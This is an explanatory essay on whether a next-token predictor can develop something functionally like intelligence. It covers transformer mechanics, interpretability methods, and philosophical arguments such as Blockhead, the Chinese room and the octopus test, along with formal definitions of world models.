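# Can a Next-Token Predictor Develop Something Like Intelligence During Training?

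## What does it mean to predict the next token?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. GPT, Claude and Llama are examples. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run a very large body of text through it and gradually adjust the numbers until the network gives high probability to whatever actually comes next, so nobody writes the rules for calculating the probabilities by hand. Programs first trained this way now hold conversations, write code and answer medical and legal exam questions.

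The dispute over whether such training can produce anything like intelligence is about what those numbers end up doing. They may only store a compressed record of which words tend to follow which, or the pressure to predict well may build internal machinery that keeps track of situations and works out answers, as intelligence does in people. This is a question about function, separate from whether any experience accompanies the machinery.

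### Tokens and probabilities

A token, the unit that the model predicts, is a word or a piece of a word. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training, usually with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often. Common words become one token and rare words become several. In an example from *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is one token despite its length, while "bestest" is split into pieces. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could process at most 1,024 tokens at once, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025).

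In the *Large Language Models* chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model predicting the next token after "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, though a real model spreads the total over its whole vocabulary. To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77 in the next prediction.

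Many tasks can be framed as next-token prediction. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good predictor puts high probability on "Charles", and then on "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin also suggest that a model could learn mathematics by predicting what follows "The square root of 4 is". But the model could just as well memorize the sentence. Much of the argument over language models comes from cases like this, where either explanation would account for the correct answer.

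### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs a measure of how far the predictions were off. The usual one is cross-entropy loss: at each position, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A probability of 0.5 on the true token costs 1 bit, 0.25 costs 2 bits, and 1/1,024 costs 10. In the example above, the loss is about 1.2 bits if the text goes on with "all" and 3.6 bits if it goes on with "that". Over a text with T predictions, the average loss is

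$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$.

The average loss cannot reach zero on ordinary text, because more than one continuation is often possible. If two continuations are equally likely, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, while an overconfident model that gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1 averages about 1.74 bits. A model therefore gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies.

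The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true token, not on how the model arrived at it. Two programs that return the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one looks them up and the other computes them.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The parameters start at random values. For each parameter, the backpropagation algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Every parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with another batch of text. Lecture slides from Wellesley College compare this to reaching the bottom of a river canyon by repeatedly looking for the steepest way down and taking a step. The comparison makes the method sound somewhat more reliable than it is. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, so the landscape can have many low points,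 and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the lowest. The program that training arrives at can therefore depend on the parameters' starting values.

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then adjust the same parameters in post-training, using worked examples, human preferences or rewards. How much ability post-training adds is a separate question.

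### The transformer

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that most major models share one design, the decoder-only transformer. A transformer first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Transformers*, 2025). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

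A layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward unit, which then works on each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin show why attention is necessary with two sentences, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but a static word embedding, which is one fixed vector per word, gives "it" the same numbers in both.

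Attention handles this by computing three more vectors at each position, called the query, key and value. At "it", the transformer multiplies the query with the key of every position up to and including "it" to get a score for each. It rescales the scores into weights that sum to 1, uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values, and adds the result to the stream at "it". In the textbook's illustration, "chicken" and "road" both get high weights, which makes sense because a left-to-right model has not yet reached "tired" or "wide", so "it" could still refer to either. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. The heads have different parameters, so they can pick up different relations.

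The feed-forward unit multiplies the vector by one table of parameters, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second table. In the original transformer, the first table expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second reduced it back to 512. After the last layer, a final table converts the stream into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which are then converted into probabilities.

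*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. A layer's output stays in the stream for later layers to use unless something removes it. The model can therefore compute in several steps. For example, layer 20 can use an intermediate result from layer 5.

Next-token training can also shape the vector at each position to help predict tokens further ahead. Later positions draw on the vectors at earlier ones, so an error at a later token also changes the parameters that shaped those earlier vectors. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses such influences to explain why transformers compute properties of the text that don't help predict the immediate next token. On some synthetic tasks, however, earlier researchers had found that the vectors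 held only what the next token required.

### Three programs that predict text

The crudest possible predictor is a lookup table that lists the correct next-token distribution for every context. No program could achieve a lower loss, but the table is impossible to build because, with GPT-2's vocabulary and a full window of 1,024 tokens, the number of contexts has more than 4,800 digits. Philosophers have still used the idea of such a table to test what intelligence requires beyond the right answers.

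N-gram counters dominated the field for decades. An n-gram counter ignores all but the last few words and counts how often each word follows them. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives figures from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Even counts like these contain some knowledge. A verb usually follows "to", and "chinese" is about six times as likely as "english" after "want", which reflects what people in Berkeley ate.

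A counter predicts better from longer contexts, but those contexts hardly ever recur. Even for pairs of words, most cells in the Berkeley table are zero, although Jurafsky and Martin chose eight words that go together. They add that the whole web is too small for counts of entire sentences. A more recent project, infini-gram, can count sequences of any length in 5 trillion tokens, but for a sentence that nobody has written before, a counter can still only fall back on whatever shorter ending it has seen.

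The third program is a network that computes. Suppose all three programs are given an addition problem that appears nowhere in the training text. The lookup table rows that could be filled from that text don't include the problem. The n-gram counter returns whichever numbers frequently follow an equals sign. A network whose parameters implement addition solves this problem and other new ones correctly.

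A neural network does not necessarily belong to this third kind. Elhage and colleagues analyzed very small transformers and found that the type of program changed with the number of layers. A model with no layers can at best approximate the statistics of word pairs, as a two-word counter does. A model with one layer of attention becomes a two-word counter plus a set of tables for patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier word A changes the odds that C follows B. They found induction heads only in models with two layers. These are attention heads that search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. An induction head works on sequences of tokens that never occurred in training, which no table of frequencies can do. These were toy models without feed-forward units, so the findings may not extend to large models, but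 they do show that one training objective can produce quite different programs.

### Looking inside a model

The programs could give the same answers on familiar text, so the most direct evidence of which one training has built comes from activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Researchers repeatedly use a few methods to study them.

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers fit to read some quantity off the activations. For example, a probe might use the vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" to classify the subject of the sentence as singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If the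 probe has found what the model uses for grammatical number, pushing the activations towards "singular" should shift probability from "are" to "is".

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known example, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

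Features are hard to find by inspection because a network represents more of them than its vectors have numbers, so a single number rarely stands for a single feature. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, gets around this by learning to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. The bridge feature was one of millions of directions that this method found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

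A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, in the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, one head records at each position which token came before it, and an induction head in the next layer uses that record to find which token to copy.

### The stochastic parrot and the levels argument

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical view its name. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using statistics about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that the model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. On this view, readers themselves supply the coherence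 they find in the output, because people habitually look for an intention behind words.

Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the phrase "stochastic parrot" originally stood for a much wider critique of scale, the sources of training data and the harms of synthetic text. Most of that critique holds regardless of what is inside the models. The part relevant here is Bender and colleagues' denial that a model's text rests on communicative intent or "any model of the world". Their reason, that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, bears on intent but is a much weaker reason for the claim about the world. Text is full of traces of the things it describes, and whether a network can use them to reconstruct something of those things is an empirical question. Bender and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers removed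 accidental cues from language tests to expose how systems had been passing them. Those experiments are real evidence of shortcuts in models from the generation of BERT, which was released in 2018.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the parrot view confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human beings by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about surviving or reproducing. Similarly, next-token prediction is the process that shaped the model, but that doesn't settle what the model does when it gets a sum right.

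Alexander admits that the analogy is slightly off. The closer counterpart of next-token prediction is the brain's learning, which, according to the theory of predictive coding, works by constantly predicting the next input from the senses. The argument holds even if that theory is wrong, because it needs only one clear case in which selection for one thing produced a mechanism that does another, and arithmetic in an evolved animal is such a case. The toy transformers support the argument without any analogy, since the same training objective produces both an induction head and a table of word pairs.

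But the toy transformer with no layers was also trained on next-token prediction, and it is a parrot by any definition. The training objective alone therefore does not determine whether a model learns more than word statistics. Alexander's argument does not support his further claim that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". People can write out the steps of addition and teach them to a child, which is independent evidence of how they add. The comparison with reproduction provides no such evidence about a language model.

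Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and makes the comparisons it needs by rotating such curves. This computation is more than a count of which tokens tend to precede a line break. It is still very modest, since a typewriter that rings a bell near the margin does much the same job and people don't consider typewriters intelligent.

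The essay's other weakness is that Alexander makes fun of a model that would answer a sum from the odds of one word fragment following another, which few informed sceptics would now defend. The better sceptical hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz mention alongside the n-gram version, is a large collection of heuristics, which are narrow rules that exploit shallow correlations and give the right answer in many cases without ever computing the general solution. The training objective would not reveal such a collection either, and researchers who examined the model's internals would also find nothing like a frequency table. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that finds verbatim memory, n-gram statistics and shallow heuristics in language models, and they think that more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside them. If they are right, the useful question is which mechanism produces the answer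 on a given task, rather than whether the whole model is a parrot.

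## What would count as functionally analogous to intelligence?

Researchers need a standard for judging whether a mechanism functions like intelligence. Two systems have the same behaviour if they would give the same response to every input, including inputs nobody ever tries. They have the same internal organisation if they keep track of corresponding information and use it in corresponding ways, whatever they are made of. A pupil who adds column by column and a mechanical calculator both carry from one column to the next, while a pupil who has memorised the answer sheet gives the same answers to the questions on it without carrying.

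To be functionally analogous to intelligence, a system would have to resemble intelligent beings to some degree in how it is organised, as well as in the answers it gives. The best-known argument for this requirement is a thought experiment about a machine that has all the right answers.

### Blockhead

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) noted that people can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. He imagined programmers with unlimited time listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. An interrogator then types a sentence, A. A machine that stores the list finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings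 that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. It could carry on any hour-long conversation, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

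Block argues that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence rather than its programmers', just as people have their own even though their parents helped to produce it. Blockhead doesn't qualify because someone else came up with each of its answers.

Another objection is that nobody could build the machine, for the same reason that nobody could build a full lookup table for GPT-2. Block roughly estimates that it would have to store $10^{1500}$ strings. He answers that his target is a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This is a good reply, but it limits what the argument shows about real systems. If a physical machine gives sensible answers to a huge range of new questions, it can't be working from a complete table. A defender of the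 behavioural definition could add a requirement that the machine avoid this explosion in size, but Block points out that this is already a condition on what happens inside the machine.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Blockhead's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. If this is right, a thorough enough test of behaviour could reveal it. But no one can test a system on every input, so knowing its mechanism would still give valuable evidence about how it would respond to untested inputs.

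The more realistic worry, which Block mentions only in passing, is a hybrid that combines a small stock of stored conversations with some simple tricks. He takes the tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 imitation of a psychiatrist, which looked for key words. If a user typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program gave one of its stock replies for "father". Such a hybrid is small enough to build, and it is much closer than a giant lookup table to the collection of heuristics that informed sceptics suspect language models use.

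Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking the way people do. He imagines Martians who behave just like humans but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument only rules out certain mechanisms. He says that Blockhead lacks a "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. He also suspects that a computer simulating every particle in a person's body would not be intelligent. This is harder to accept, since the simulation would contain a counterpart of every step in the person's thinking.

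### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is that running the right program isn't enough for understanding, however rich its processing. He imagined a person who can't read Chinese sitting in a room with books of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person uses the rules to look up the characters by shape and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as fluent answers. Searle held that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program does nothing more than the person does.

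The most influential response, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and notes, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and leave the room, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders then say that the memorised rules would form a second system in the same head, and that the person's sense of not understanding Chinese is no evidence about whether that system does. The exchange tends to stop there, because each side relies on an intuition that the other doesn't share.

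Searle doesn't specify what the rule books contain, which is a more useful question when the topic is function. If they list a reply for each conversation, the room works like Blockhead, except that a person looks up the replies. But the rules could instead require the clerk to keep notes on where each character in a story is, update them whenever someone moves, and consult them before answering. Searle would deny that this amounts to understanding, and he may be right, but the room would still contain a record of the story, and its answers would depend on that record.

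### The octopus test and the grounding problem

A different objection is that a model can't learn meanings from forms alone. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) and the stochastic-parrot paper both make this argument. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use $e$ to communicate, and it defines understanding as recovering $i$ from $e$.

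Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from the statistics of the messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

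This has turned out to be a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would be able to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so they consider a stronger version of the thought experiment in which the castaways never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean something only to the humans who read them, but in this version the objection no longer predicts any failure.

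Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply to the stronger version starts from Stevan Harnad's older symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary goes from word to word and never reaches the things the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking words to more words, database entries or even stored sensory images does not solve the problem, because all of these are further representations. A solution needs referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding, despite thinking that the problem remains unsolved.

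On their account, a state inside a system refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process kept the state because it carried that information. The selection requirement explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke wasn't selected to carry that information. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion such as Kanizsa's triangle makes them fire where there is no edge.

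Training could give a network's states a similar history. Text contains information about the world, and gradient descent preserves states that reduce errors. If training preserves a state because it tracks some fact, then activating it when the fact doesn't hold is a mistake. In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say their case is most straightforward for post-training that rewards factual accuracy, since success there depends on the facts. They are more tentative about next-token prediction alone. Their best example is a model that predicts legal moves in a board game, where tracking the position helps predict the next move.

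Coelho Mollo and Millière also compare the octopus to an imaginary network that learns from recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done. It predicts the next few seconds of a recording, much as a language model predicts the next token. This network would connect words with sights and movements in great detail but, like the octopus, would have received only records of people's contact with the world. They conclude that recordings and text carry different amounts of information, but that neither gives a network direct access to things.

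Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, which would mean that a controller has grounded states too. This is probably compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, because they don't claim that grounded states are enough for understanding or a mind. Grounding explains how a state could be right or wrong about something. Intelligence would require much more than a few such states. Researchers also need a way to check what a network's states contain.

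### A formal definition of a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that experimenters can test. It begins with a network that computes a function $f: X \to Y$ from inputs to outputs. The inputs come from a world $W$ through an observation function $\alpha: W \to X$. In the paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, $W$ is a living room, $\alpha$ is the camera, $X$ contains the camera images, and $Y$ contains the motor commands.

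They then cut the network in the middle, so that

$$f = f_2 \circ f_1, \qquad f_1: X \to Z, \qquad f_2: Z \to Y.$$

The small circle means that $f_1$ runs first and $f_2$ runs on its result. $Z$ is the space of activations at the cut. In a transformer, these can be the residual streams at all positions after some layer. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $g: Z \to M$ and $\varphi_1: W \to M$, such that

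$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

For the vacuum cleaner, $M$ could be the robot's position on a floor plan. A person can apply $\varphi_1$ by looking at the room and marking the robot's position on the plan. An experimenter can instead take the camera image, run the first half of the network and apply $g$ to the activations. If both methods give the same point on the plan, the network contains a model of the robot's position. Real networks are never exact, so in practice the two points only have to be close.

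The functions have to be simple because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could work out the position from almost any activations that preserve the image, so almost any such activations would satisfy the definition. Experimenters therefore fix a limited class of functions in advance. For $g$ they usually choose linear functions, which makes $g$ a linear probe. For $\varphi_1$ they often have to settle for judgements that a human labeller can make quickly.

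Li and colleagues deliberately left the network's performance out of their definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. The definition also covers only the current state of the world, so satisfying it is not evidence that a network can plan or simulate what an action would do.

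Some very uninteresting cases still fit the definition, and Li and colleagues add three conditions to deal with them.

A world model is *learned* if the input didn't already contain it in an equally readable form. In symbols, there is no simple function $h: X \to M$ such that $h = g \circ f_1$. Counts of which words occur together, for example, already encode some geography in a roughly linear form, so finding geography with a linear probe doesn't show that the network learned it. Physical measurements can have the same problem. Floris Takens proved that $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the state of a system with $n$ dimensions. A pendulum has two dimensions, position and speed, so five successive readings may already contain everything that a probe finds in the network. One safeguard is to replace $f_1$ with a random function and see whether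 a probe works just as well.

A world model is *emergent* if there is also no simple function $k: Y \to M$ that recovers it from the output, so that $k \circ f_2 = g$. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative can be expected to represent the label just before its output, so that representation isn't emergent. "Emergent" here doesn't refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

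Finally, a world model is *causal* if the output depends on it. The activations might consist of two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, with a perfect floor plan in $Z_1$ and a second half of the network that reads only $Z_2$. A probe would succeed, but the plan would do nothing. The strongest form of dependence is that $M$ determines the whole output, so that some function $\varphi_2: M \to Y$ satisfies $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$. Li and colleagues think this may be achievable for small synthetic tasks, but don't expect anyone to find such a model in ChatGPT. A weaker form looks at one aspect $A$ of the output, which a function $r: Y \to A$ extracts, and requires a function $\varphi_2: M \to A$ such that

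$$r \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g.$$

The aspect must also vary across inputs, because otherwise a constant would satisfy the equation. Experimenters test for dependence by intervening on the activations.

A model may also meet these conditions for only part of the world, $W' \subset W$, such as stories about one kind of situation. Li and colleagues call this a local world model and suspect that nobody will find anything more general in general-purpose systems. They add that approximate agreement allows a network to use a world model for some predictions and miscellaneous heuristics for the rest.

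### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues apply the definition to a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network was given no sentiment labels during training, yet one of its activations, the sentiment neuron, was a state-of-the-art indicator of whether a review was positive or negative.

| Symbol | Role in the definition | In the review network |
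|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | The reviewers, their feelings and the circumstances in which they wrote |
| $\alpha$ | Observation | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| $X$ | Input | The text of a review so far |
| $Z$ | Activations at the cut | The values of the network's neurons |
| $Y$ | Output | The next character |
| $M$ | World model | The reviewer's sentiment |
| $\varphi_1$ | From world to model | A human labeller's judgement |
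| $g$ | From activations to model | Reading off the value of one neuron |

The model counts as emergent because the next character of a review reveals very little about the reviewer's mood. Whether it was learned depends on what it is compared with. Here $g$ reads off a single coordinate, and no single character of the input would reveal the sentiment, so by that comparison it was learned. That test is easy to pass, though, because a weighted count of words such as "excellent" and "refund" would do much better than any one character. The neuron's state-of-the-art accuracy suggests that it also did better than such a count.

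To test for causality, Radford and colleagues held the neuron at a fixed value while the network generated text. Human labellers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. In the notation above, $A$ is the sentiment of the generated text and $r$ is the labellers' judgement of it. The neuron therefore affects the sentiment of the output, though it doesn't determine which character comes next. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider their results unclear.

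The example also shows that the definition is easy to meet. The network's entire model of the reviewer is one number. This is more than a record of which characters tend to follow which, but it is hardly intelligence, and a useful standard has to distinguish it from richer cases.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a model connects.

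In *conceptual understanding*, the model connects different appearances of the same thing. An example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to a human concept.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to represent facts, including facts that change. A model could complete "Michael Jordan is a" with "basketball player" because the string is common, or because it has linked a representation of Jordan to one of the profession. In the second case, the model should also be able to use that link to answer questions worded quite differently.

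*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. For example, a network with a circuit for addition doesn't need to memorise a thousand separate sums. Researchers have watched small networks move from memorised answers to a general rule during training, a shift they call grokking.

The sentiment neuron belongs at most to the conceptual tier. A representation of the pieces on a board would belong to the state-of-the-world tier, and a procedure for working out the legal moves from any position would belong to the principled tier.

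In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) instead treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands some property of its target to the extent that its predictions come from an internal model of real regularities. A regularity is real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. Blockhead scores zero on this measure because its list compresses nothing. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often reach some understanding, but that it tends to consist of fragments, each reliable in its own area, with few unifying principles. He also warns that understanding a language is separate from understanding the world it describes, and that the two need different evidence.

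### Does tracking the world amount to understanding it?

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that a system could represent every relevant state, and every rule for how states change, and still not understand what is going on. Its clearest example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. If the network finds a divisor, the dominoes along one particular branch fall. Because 641 is prime, those dominoes never fall.

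Suppose someone asks why a certain domino in the branch stayed up. A system that tracks each domino can accurately answer that none of its neighbours fell, and can give the same answer about the neighbours. But the explanation people want is that 641 is prime, and primality is not a property of any domino.

Gupta and Pruthi make similar points about proofs and theories. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Someone could simulate electrons jumping between the fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the orbits to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. That person doesn't understand the theory according to Karl Popper's view, which Gupta and Pruthi adopt for this example.

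An obvious answer is to add "641 is prime" to the list of states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if states can include any abstraction, the idea of a world model fits every case and explains nothing. This objection is fair when someone adds abstractions after the fact, but it is weaker against Li and colleagues' definition, which requires experimenters to specify $M$ and the permitted functions in advance. For a network that predicts which dominoes will fall, researchers could test whether a linear probe reads primality from its activations but not from its input, and whether changing that representation changes the predicted path of the falling dominoes. The experiment could easily fail, so the hypothesis is falsifiable.

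The Bohr example is harder to handle this way, because knowing what a theory is for involves knowing how it relates to a body of earlier problems. Gupta and Pruthi argue that evidence of a world model doesn't establish that an AI system has this understanding. They don't claim that AI systems are incapable of it.

### Map users and mapmakers

Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that reasoning well with a rich representation doesn't show that a model could acquire another one. Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same search procedure. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes the mapmaker never thought of. Both then receive reports about a different environment, covering all fifteen possible connections between six places. One system records them in a new map, while the other keeps using the old map. Questions about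 the original six places could not have distinguished the two systems, however many were asked.

How a system acquires new structure also matters. In another of Wu's examples, devices have four features, each present or absent, and one of six possible rules decides which devices belong to a category. One system can work out the rule from six well-chosen examples and then classify the ten combinations it hasn't seen. Another can apply any of the six rules perfectly once someone describes it, but can't find the rule from examples. Both systems would have "learned the concept", so Wu recommends that researchers state whether a system received the rule or inferred it.

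For language models, this separates the training process from the model it produces. If a network trained on game transcripts represents the board, as experiments on Othello-GPT suggest, the training process has made a map and the trained model can use it. It is a separate question whether the trained model could also learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by watching people play. Fixed parameters don't rule this out, because activations still change as a model reads its input. Wu cites work by von Oswald and colleagues in which attention layers perform steps equivalent to gradient descent within a single run.

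Wu's argument shows only that being able to use a map doesn't guarantee being able to make one. It isn't evidence that any actual model lacks the second ability. A model that did lack it could still have the first, since people reason well with many concepts they could never have discovered themselves. But learning from unfamiliar evidence is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, so an experiment that shows only that a model uses a representation supports a narrower claim.

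### A checklist for reading experiments

Few experiments test everything at once. These questions help to establish how much a particular result shows:

1. Is the state readable? A simple probe should recover it from the activations, on examples that the researchers did not use to fit the probe.
2. Was it already in the input? The same kind of probe should do clearly worse on the raw input, on word counts and on the activations of an untrained network. It is also worth checking that the task didn't simply ask for the state as its output.
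3. Does the model use it? Changing the state during a run should change the output in the way the hypothesis predicts.
4. Is it valid on new cases? The most informative ones differ from the training data in ways that would defeat stored answers and narrow rules.
5. Is it consistent? If two inputs lead to the same situation by different routes, the model should treat them as the same from then on.
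6. Can the system acquire new structure? This takes observations from an unfamiliar environment, with no description of its rules, followed by questions that the observations don't answer directly.

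## Does accurate prediction require a model of what produced the text?

The argument for yes usually starts by showing that there are too many possible contexts for a full lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible contexts of just 20 tokens. The 5 trillion tokens in the infini-gram collection contain at most $5 \times 10^{12}$ of them. Most of the $10^{94}$ are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{20}$ contexts, or 20 million for every one in the collection. Even very short phrases can be new. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, reports that a Google search found the words "tickled an echidna" nowhere on the internet.

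A model that gives sensible probabilities in new contexts must therefore generalise somehow, but the count doesn't show how. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated new text using only books. He opened a book at random, read until he came to the word he had just written, copied out the word that followed it, and repeated the procedure with another book. One of his samples begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". The sequence is new, but each pair of adjacent words came from a book. The model could therefore still be a large collection of partial counts and heuristics, and any stronger conclusion has to rest on how accurate its predictions are.

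### Prediction as compression

Shannon wanted to know how few bits people need to send a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model. Before each token, both run it on the text so far and get the same probabilities. They can then use a code that gives a token with probability $p$ about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so likelier tokens get shorter codes. The cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the tokens in the text. If a better model lowers this loss from 3 bits per token to 2, the encoded text is about a third shorter.

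There is a limit to this. If $P$ is the true distribution of the text and $Q$ is the model's, the expected loss is

$$H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the extra loss from the model's errors, and training can reduce only this term.

An ordinary zip program compresses text by finding repeated strings, and nobody thinks it understands the text, so compression alone is not a sign of understanding. The stronger claim is that a predictor can get close to the limit of compression only by using facts about whatever the text describes. In a 2023 podcast interview, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

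Williamson illustrates the idea with a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. The proof projects a curve onto a line. One sentence lists where the projection has a certain property and then names an exception, which Williamson hides. From the paragraph alone, a mathematician can tell that the missing token stands for a point, but not which point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting tokens necessarily has some sort of understanding.

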